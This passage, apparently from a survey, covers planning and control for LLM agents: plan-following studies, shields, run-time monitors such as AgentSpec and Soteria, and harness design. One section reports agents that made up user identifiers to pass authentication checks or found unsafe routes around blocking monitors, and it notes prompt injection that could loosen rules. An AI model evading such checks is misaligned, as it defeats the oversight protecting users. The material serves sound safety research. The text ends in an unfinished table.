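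Much of the recent evidence comes from agents that work with text, websites and code. The usual baseline is ReAct, in which a language model writes brief reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the alternative, plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole plan before it starts. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), ReAct can respond to a surprise immediately but needs a model call for every action, while plan-then-execute incurs most of its cost at the start and can make the remaining steps faster and cheaper.

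Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared these approaches with the same models and tools. Their agents did household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), used websites (WebArena and Mind2Web) and fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). Some had no plan, and some wrote a plan that then stayed in a ReAct agent's prompt. For the others, control code enforced one of four patterns:

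- fixed: the agent follows the plan it wrote at the start
- revised: the agent updates the remaining steps after each result
- delegated: one model call divides the task into subgoals and hands them to others
- search: the agent carries out several plans separately and a judge picks the best attempt

The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed:

| | No plan | Plan in prompt | Fixed | Revised | Delegated | Search |
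|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Across these four benchmarks and three models, it raised the success rate in six cases and lowered it in six, by at most 4.4 percentage points. Enforcing a plan did not always help either, since DeepSeek did worse on WebArena with a fixed or revised plan than with none.

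Revising the plan helped DeepSeek on all four benchmarks, but it helped Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 in only three of eight cases. It helped all three models with household chores, but Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 both fixed more bugs when they kept to the original plan.

The large gains came from delegation and search. Search has an advantage because it gets several attempts, so the researchers ran the ReAct agent three times and had the same judge choose the best run. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena. The gap between enforced patterns and ReAct agents grew on longer tasks in both benchmarks.

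The models were poor at choosing a pattern. DeepSeek completed 72% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the pattern itself and 92% when it always used search. No model's choices were reliably better than the same choices assigned to tasks at random.

Stronger models may need less enforced structure but can still benefit from it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that supplied control procedures still helped agents running on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

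### Does the plan govern the actions?

Agents given a plan in the prompt often don't follow all of it, so reading the plan may not tell a designer what the agent will do. Oota and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model, these made up 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 42% to 68% on WebArena.

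Agents followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable with such a strict test. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of following each step, it would follow 41% of four-step plans in full, 26% of six-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans.

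These figures are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the automatic check and the two people was about the same.

Even a plan that controls the agent may not describe the whole run. With delegation, DeepSeek completed 84% of the ALFWorld tasks but finished every step of its plan in only 37%, so it succeeded without finishing the plan in nearly half of the tasks. A model's ratings of the plans' quality were also poor predictors of which tasks would succeed.

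Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a plan written by people. It has four phases, which are to navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software, using four models and eight versions of the plan. They scored each run as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

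Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, order is the share that appear in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds other phases. An agent that only navigates and patches skips two of the four planned phases but still gets a fairly high score, (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

An agent may follow the steps in its plan for reasons other than the plan. With no plan, the coding model Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch in that order, probably because it had learned this routine in training. A better test is to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral usually still reproduced the bug first. When the plan left reproduction out, Devstral and GPT-5 mini still often did it, but less consistently than with no plan, which suggests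 that the plan had some influence.

The standard plan still helped, since all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the largest drops, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues concluded that a plan with a missing phase can do more harm than no plan. Part of that harm had little to do with planning, because DeepSeek-R1 often began writing tool calls in the wrong format when the plan changed.

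The standard plan helped these agents more consistently than self-written plans helped the agents in Oota and colleagues' study. Hand-written plans may therefore work better, but the two studies used different models, and no experiment compared the two kinds of plan directly. The best models available in late 2026 are stronger than all seven in these studies and may follow plans more closely.

An agent can be right to depart from a plan. Across the four models, agents fixed a bug without the plan but not with it in 96 cases, 31 of which remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but written an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch but failed to pass the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have seen the solution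 in training.

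## Using structure to restrict what an agent may do

Violating a prohibition is more serious than departing from a plan, because an agent that departs from a plan may still complete its task, while a single violation can do the damage the designer wanted to prevent. It therefore matters whether a restriction makes an act impossible, penalizes it or only discourages it.

### The clean-room door

Suppose a robot delivers samples to a clean room and must never enter while the room's outer door is open. In temporal logic, the requirement is

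ALWAYS [outer door open IMPLIES NOT entering]

The robot loses 1 point for every second a delivery takes. An open door closes with probability 1/12 each second, so a robot that waits for it to close loses 12 points on average.

The designer can make the forbidden entry impossible by writing a partial program that offers the enter action only when the door is closed, or by adding a filter that removes the action whenever the door is open. The robot then never breaks the rule, even at the start of training, provided the sensor works and the door can't open while the robot is on its way through.

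The designer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot enters without waiting. If the penalty is 10 points, the best policy is to go straight in, because waiting loses 12. If it is 15, the best policy is to wait, but the robot has to break the rule a few times to learn this. The penalty's effect also depends on everything else that influences the reward. If a stiff hinge later reduces the door's chance of closing to 1/20 per second, waiting loses 20 points, and a robot that is still learning will go back to entering without waiting.

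Finally, she can discourage entry without forbidding it. Advice might initially raise the estimated value of waiting by 5 points, but if the reward contains no penalty for entering, the robot will learn that entering is 12 points better and do so despite the advice. With a language model, she can write the rule in the prompt, but whether it is followed depends on how reliably the model follows instructions.

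In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions in simulated customer service. One rule in the prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there. Overall, it complied with the policies 77.4% of the time, and GPT-5 complied 83.7% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an instruction alone still does not guarantee compliance.

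### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could violate a stated requirement. It has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), using a hot-water tank to explain it.

The agent opens and closes the tank's inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds. The designer and a program build the shield as follows:

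1. The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, and the program converts it to an automaton. The automaton remembers, for example, how recently the valve switched.
2. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw off 0 to 1. The model leaves out probabilities and energy use.
3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states. The environment chooses how the level changes, within the model's limits, and the agent chooses the valve's position. The agent loses if it ever violates the requirement.
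4. The program works backward from the losing states. It marks a state as dangerous if the environment can force a loss from there whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no more dangerous states.
5. The shield permits an action only if no response by the environment can lead to a dangerous state.

For example, if the valve must stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres is dangerous, because 2 more litres would bring it to 100. If it must stay open for two more seconds, 96 is dangerous, because the level could be 98 a second later. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to that state, so the shield forbids it. Opening it at 93 is safe, since the level can reach at most 99. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. Otherwise the agent is free to learn whatever saves energy.

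A designer who writes a partial program chooses which behaviour to remove, and she may remove something useful, as when Dietterich's taxi could not turn around. A shield requires her to state only what must not happen. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. The second method also works for an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

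When the shield replaces an action, the agent can record either a penalty or the replacement's reward for the action it originally chose. If it records the replacement's reward, it may learn to choose unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Tests and assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four environments:

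- **Grid worlds.** A robot visited coloured regions in order without crashing. On one of the two maps, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. There, a learner with large penalties instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward, while shielded learners did.
- **Driving.** A simulated car drove around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, although each crash brought a penalty. With one, it never crashed, and it learned faster.
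- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations without changing the score.
- **Water tank.** Learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

An agent that earns a high reward may still break the rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world with lava in which an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

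Alshiekh and colleagues ran small experiments in which the shields had reliable information. The Seaquest shield, for example, read the oxygen level directly from the simulator. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly by ignoring features that don't affect safety, but that real applications may be far larger.

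A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second, the tank's shield would permit every action from then on, because the rules of the game treat any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. An alarm for this case would be a useful addition.

A model that covers every possibility may leave the agent no safe action. A drone, for example, can't rule out every collision with aircraft that fly erratically. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which permit an action if its risk is below a threshold. Someone then has to supply the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields can violate the safety requirement if they treat probabilities estimated from data as exact. Its shields instead use a range for each probability.

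### Restraining bolts

The person who restricts an agent may not be the one who built it, and may care about things the agent can't perceive. For this situation, *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and an automaton built from a temporal-logic formula. The agent receives extra reward for satisfying the formula and observes the automaton's current state, but not the sensor readings. It then learns much as it would with a reward machine.

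In one test, a robot served drinks and snacks at a simulated party. It could perceive where people and items were, but not who the people were or what they had already received. The bolt had this information, and it required exactly one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to comply after about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, two agents with different abilities, both under the same bolt, learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. In every experiment, the researchers set the time limit long enough for the agents to find a compliant policy.

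The robot could learn whom to refuse alcohol because the guests sat in fixed places, but a restraining bolt can't always make up for a missing sensor. The automaton for the clean-room rule has only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and neither shows whether the door is open. A robot without a door sensor would be punished for some entries and not others, and couldn't predict which. A shield connected to the bolt's door sensor would block the forbidden entries.

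De Giacomo and colleagues give a proof that the best policy doesn't depend on the hidden features. One step assumes that, given what the agent already observes, the features' current values don't help predict their next values. This is false for a door, because an open door is likely to still be open a second later.

A restraining bolt is an incentive, so its designer has to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are. De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee compliance during training or afterwards, partly because a bolt may require something the agent can't do.

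### Run-time rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that transfers money. Ordinary code carries out these calls and can check each one first. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such checks. The clean-room rule would look like this:

```
rule @clean_room
trigger
    enter_clean_room
check
    outer_door_open
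enforce
    stop
end
```

In AgentSpec, the trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take. The check calls ordinary functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, the program can stop the agent, ask the user for permission, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is closer to a suggestion, because the model again decides what to do. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent declares the task finished.

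In tests with a simulated household robot, some instructions were dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Another agent received 750 risky programming instructions in 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%, based on adding up the paper's results by category. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, a false-alarm rate of 17%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the test gives little evidence about risks that nobody anticipated.

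Checking the rules took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, could write some of the rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another didn't flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

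### Rules about sequences

Many rules concern the order of actions. For example, a customer-service agent must identify a customer before it opens her order. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which records every tool call and its result. Before each new call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the model must generate a different call.

In tests, agents running on open-weight models complied 38% of the time without enforcement, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed slightly more tasks, 75.2% instead of 71.8%, probably because it could look for the correct call after one was blocked.

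A monitor that only blocks calls can't ensure that an agent does something later. If the agent has to read every file back after writing it, the monitor can refuse other calls but can't make the agent read the file. The Soteria system (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a plan before the agent starts. A language model writes the plan as a state machine, and a verifier tests whether every path through it obeys the rules, including rules that require later steps. During execution, a monitor checks each call. If it blocks one, the agent can look in the plan for another path.

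The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files, documents and terminals.

| Tasks | Method | Completed | Completed with no violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Policy in prompt only | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| Airline | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 | $0.34 |
| Airline | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
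| Retail | Policy in prompt only | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| Retail | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 | $0.38 |
| Retail | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | Policy in prompt only | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
| Toolathlon | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 | $0.93 |
| Toolathlon | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict. The airline and retail results fit that conclusion, but on Toolathlon, if violations are ignored, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with the policy only in the prompt.

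The verified plans alone did little to prevent violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with a verified one built from reusable parts, while Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 22. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero for both models, and both then completed more tasks without a violation. Like the agents in the previous section, these agents often departed from their plans, so preventing violations required checking the actions themselves.

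The perfect compliance scores show that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture everything in the airline's policy, because the researchers counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

### How a restricted agent can still do harm

A shield or monitor depends on the accuracy of its detectors. Suppose the clean-room sensor reports an open door as closed in 1% of readings, independently each time. A robot that waits at an open door for a minute and checks every second has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% chance of getting at least one false "closed" reading, which would allow it to enter.

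Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, designed shields that estimate ranges for the sensors' error rates from labelled data and allow for uncertainty about the true state. The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary shield's because it covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. A cautious shield can also block every action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that shields can lead an agent into states where they permit no action, even when its perception is perfect.

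Language-model agents can also give a check false information. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. Some found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the direct one.

The requirements may be incomplete. If the clean room has a service hatch and the designer's rule mentions only the main entrance, a robot can obey the rule and still let in dust. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do, and can have a language model update the rules during a task. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the system's guarantees depend heavily on whether people have written correct and complete rules. Automatic updates add another risk, because malicious text in a tool's output could lead the model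 to relax the rules.

Finally, a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. If a rule requires confirmation for transfers above $1,000, an agent can send twelve transfers of $900 without confirmation. Probabilistic shields can have the same problem. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, and at each step the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. Suppose the shield permits the risky action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by choosing only safe actions afterward. If the shield doesn't account for risks already taken, it will permit the risky action every time, and an agent that always chooses it has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster. A shield that accounts for earlier choices would permit it only once.

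Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built *ProbGuard* to predict such harm. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but a rule that reacts only after ten minutes would react too late. ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how likely the agent is to move from one type of situation to another. It then estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

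In driving tests, it warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds before at stricter thresholds. With household agents, prompting the model again when the risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

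## Hand-written workflows around language-model agents

The monitors in AgentSpec and Agent-C are ordinary code between a language model and its tools. They are part of the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that make a language model an agent. A model on its own only continues a text. The harness assembles the text the model reads, turns its output into actions and determines when to call it again.

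*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into four parts: a description of the agent's role and goals, a procedure with intermediate checks and a stopping rule, the tools, and a system for storing and retrieving memories. A designer's knowledge of how a task breaks into steps goes mostly into the procedure. Much of the rest involves no knowledge of the task, such as a tool for reading files, which is useful for both fixing bugs and planning a holiday.

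### Workflows and choice points

In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSwift*, define it as a graph whose nodes are calls to a language model. Each node has its own model, prompt, output format and temperature (a setting for how random the output is), and the edges determine which call comes next. A workflow for a shop's email might look like this:

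```
handle(email):
    kind = MODEL("refund request or other?", email)          # choice point 1
    if kind is refund request:
        order = look_up_order(email)
        if MODEL("do the rules allow it?", email, order):    # choice point 2
            pay_refund(order)
    send(MODEL("write a reply", email))                      # choice point 3
```

An agent, in the narrower sense of the word, chooses its own steps:

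```
until the model declares the task finished:
    run(MODEL("choose the next tool call", goal, everything so far))
```

The workflow is close to a partial program, with `MODEL` where Dietterich's taxi program has `CHOOSE`. The program looks up the order before it considers a refund, whatever the model outputs. The agent's loop is like the least constrained of Parr and Russell's machines, which leaves every decision to a single choice point. Many real harnesses fall in between: their code sets out a few steps, and the model freely chooses tools within each one.

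Partial programs and language-model workflows differ in how their choices improve. In a partial program, every pass through a choice point updates the learner's estimates, and Parr and Russell proved that the choices converge to the best ones the program allows. A language model normally keeps the same weights from one email to the next, so if it misreads a certain kind of request once, it will probably do so again. There is also no guarantee that its choices are the best the workflow allows.

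The model's answers are also open-ended. Dietterich's learner picks one of four directions, but a model can reply "partly" to a yes-or-no question, so the code has to check its output. At choice point 3, the model could promise a refund that the program never paid. A learner at a choice point can also use the whole joint state, while the model can use only what the code passes to it. In the example, the code doesn't tell it whether the shop refunded anything before it writes the reply.

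### Same model, different harness

Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source harnesses for fixing bugs, all running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the same 300 issues. The best harness solved 147 of them. Together, the five harnesses solved 184 different issues, only 52 of which every harness solved. They concluded that the model could solve 37 issues that the best harness left unsolved.

Some of those 37 probably reflect extra attempts rather than better structure. If a harness has a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each run, it has a 97% chance of fixing it at least once in five runs but only a 3% chance of fixing it every time. Five runs of the same harness would therefore also produce a large total and a small overlap. The difference between individual harnesses is better evidence that structure matters. The weakest solved 102 issues with the same model, and a gap of 45 is too large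 to explain by luck.

The choice of model usually matters more. Rodionov cites Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, the model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the architecture did, although the architecture still made a difference for any given model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), however, attributes between 1% and 4% of the variation in results across a whole leaderboard to the harness and about the same to the model, and its estimates differ on which share is larger.

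### One changed instruction

Comparisons of complete harnesses don't show which part made the difference. Rodionov changed one part at a time. His agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could read files, write programs and run them. A small script started Codex on the task and restarted the conversation whenever Codex stopped too early. The same agent, with no code for any particular environment, worked on three sets of tasks:

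- ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover
- AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits
- Terminal-Bench, 89 practical jobs on a computer's command line

The baseline version told Codex to keep working until the task was complete. The Stop-and-report version told it to continue only while it felt confident, and to stop and report anything that made it unsure. Nobody read the reports, and the script reminded Codex of its goal, suggested rereading the description of the environment and told it to carry on.

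Rodionov also tested two harnesses with code specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The first differed from Stop-and-report only in that the script, instead of Codex, reset the level after a loss. The second, a specialized agent from his earlier work, also controlled the resets. It sorted the observations by level and attempt, and required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked. Neither harness contained any rules or solutions that the general agent lacked.

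The table shows average scores on the 25 public games. An agent scores higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions. The numbers in brackets show token use in millions, with each input token counted as a fraction of an output token because input tokens are cheaper.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted resets | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
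| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The changed instruction raised the score by between 1.37 and 7.29 points. Each average covers only two or three runs through the games, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, though the score rose in all four comparisons. Scripting the resets recovered between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to the specialized agent. This is surprising because the general agent's instructions already said to reset after losing and to avoid it otherwise, so the script only made the agent follow that rule more reliably.

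Rodionov had developed the new instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the labyrinths were a fairer test. The labyrinth score rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and fell by 0.20 points in the eighth. Terminal-Bench scores changed little, by between −1.50 and +2.25 points.

Useful information could also make the agent perform worse. In some runs, the agent first solved seven tutorial labyrinths with open maps. After this practice, GPT-5.5 scored lower on the next labyrinth, with the baseline's score at extra high effort falling from 63.3 to 58.4. GPT-5.6-sol improved at extra high effort, and at maximum effort the results were mixed.

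### Structure or extra computation?

In Rodionov's table, higher scores came with higher costs for each model and effort level. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, scripted resets tripled the number of tokens, so the agent may have done better simply because it did more thinking. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort, where scripted resets added 7.3 points and used 11% more tokens. Better play may also increase token use, because an agent that gets further in a game has more levels to play.

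Separating the two would require giving the baseline agent the same budget, which Rodionov didn't do. Oota and colleagues came closer by giving their ReAct agent three attempts and a judge, and the structured search still performed better.

Other experiments show that a harness can raise scores while reducing computation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly with the benchmark's official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

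The same two changes helped a stronger model even more. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 54.8% with the standard harness, at a cost of $40,705, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at a cost of $18,817. These tests used a separate, non-public set of games. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results*, the benchmark's official table, lists only the 100% score.

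The adapted harness gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which would help with any long task. It contains no guidance on how to play and no knowledge of how the task divides into parts, so the 30-point gap on the best models does not prove that hand-written structure of that kind still matters.

Combining OpenAI's results with Rodionov's gives a rough idea of how much each kind of help contributed. All the scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum effort:

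| Harness | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's | keeps reasoning, summarizes old moves | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's baseline | files, a command line and Python | 89.6 |
| Stop-and-report | an instruction to stop when unsure | 91.0 |
| With scripted resets | control of one decision | 93.3 |
| Specialized agent | organized records, a written account of the game | 97.9 |

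The second and third rows are not a controlled comparison because, for instance, Rodionov's agent also saw each screen as an image, while OpenAI's received only text. Still, most of the improvement came from memory and general tools, and procedures for how to work added about eight points at the end.

### Will stronger models still need it?

One reading of this evidence, following Sutton's bitter lesson, is that a strong enough model will write whatever procedures it needs, and the designer's versions will become unnecessary or get in the way. GPT-6 Astra already does some of this. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and compared the programs' predictions with what happened. In the standard harness, where it could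 only keep notes, it invented a compact notation for positions and plans.

Extra structure can fail to help weaker models too. ARC Prize described a prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition that was built on a template for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The entry's best run had all of its extra structure turned off.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, tried to measure whether structure gets in the way. They studied systems in which a language model writes and improves heuristics, which are quick rules for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. To measure how much of each system people had designed, they added up three numbers:

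components that select candidates + kinds of model call + log₁₀(1 + total model calls)

Evolution of Heuristics, for example, scores 2 + 4 + 2.92 = 8.92. Their own system, SimpleEvol, repeatedly asks the model to improve a single heuristic and scores 1 + 2 + 3.00 = 6.00. They then ran the systems with ten models and measured how steeply each system's results improved with model strength. Systems with less human design improved more steeply, and SimpleEvol usually improved the most steeply.

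However, the slope depends on the unusual scale Zhu and colleagues used, which is 1 divided by the gap between the solution found and the best known one. Halving a gap of 10% raises this number from 10 to 20, while halving a gap of 2% raises it from 50 to 100. A system that was already good therefore gets a steeper slope for the same relative improvement. Their simpler finding, that SimpleEvol gave the best results with most of the models on each problem, doesn't depend on this scale. But that finding is about designs for a search procedure, and a strong model might benefit more from a breakdown of the task itself.

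On the other reading, supplied procedures will keep helping, because a model can have all the information it needs and still fail to use it consistently. Rodionov's resets are an example. His table can support either view, depending on how one measures the benefit. The specialized agent's lead over Stop-and-report shrank from 18 points with the weakest configuration to 7 with the strongest. But with the strongest configuration, Stop-and-report was only 9 points short of a perfect score, so the specialized agent closed about three quarters of that gap, compared with just over a quarter with the weakest.

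Later models have largely removed the need for hand-written procedures on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6-sol needed a specialized harness to reach 97.9 on the public games. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months after GPT-5.6, scored 99.9% on the non-public games with better memory and no advice on how to play. Hand-written procedures may still help on tasks that the best models can't yet do reliably, but designers should expect to retest them with each new model and delete those that no longer help.

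### Harnesses written by models

A model can also write the procedures once, in advance, as code that it or a cheaper model then uses. Earlier methods of this kind proposed complete harnesses, tested each one and kept the best. This testing is expensive. Hao and colleagues report that a single search with one such method, ADAS, cost about $500 with only 20 sample tasks.

AgentSwift tests fewer agent designs by predicting which ones are worth testing. Its search starts from human-designed agents and swaps, rewrites or repairs their workflows, memory, tools and planning. A small language model, trained on designs with known scores, estimates how well each new combination will do, so the search runs only the promising ones. The researchers collected 220 scored examples for this model.

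Hao and colleagues' ReCreate system gets more information from each run. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads records of an agent's actions and looks for the cause of each failure. In one case, a bug-fixing agent saved its changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty. ReCreate added a check of the patch before submission, and this step alone raised the success rate by over 2%. A second round of edits combines the fixes from several tasks and removes those that apply to only one.

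With GPT-5-mini doing the tasks, ReCreate's harnesses averaged 66.2 over 13 sets of tasks, compared with 60.6 for the best competing method. Compared with the best human-designed method, ReCreate raised the score from 64.5 to 77.0 for data analysis with NumPy, but only from 58.8 to 60.2 for fixing bugs in Django. The human-designed methods were general techniques such as reasoning step by step, so the results don't show that ReCreate can beat an expert who writes a harness for one kind of task. When GPT-5-mini also edited the harness, results in most fields were no better than with the human-designed methods.

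Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, started with almost no procedure. Their first harness could call a model and some tools but had no strategy. Growing Harness, their method, improves it as follows:

1. The harness attempts training tasks until it has collected several failures, and records which functions ran in each.
2. A model rewrites the code to fix all the failures together. It may change only the entry function and functions that ran in the failed attempts, and may add a few new ones.
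3. The new harness tries the failed tasks again.
4. After enough repairs, the harness takes a test on 50 separate tasks. If it does worse than at the last test, the program undoes every change since then.

The instructions to the rewriting model favour code for routine work, such as checking formats, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop, and keep model calls for interpreting text and writing answers. The result is a workflow whose choice points come from experience. On WebArena-Verified, a set of tasks on websites, Li and colleagues compared it with an agent that chose every tool call itself:

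| Model | Agent choosing its own steps | Model calls per task | Learned harness | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
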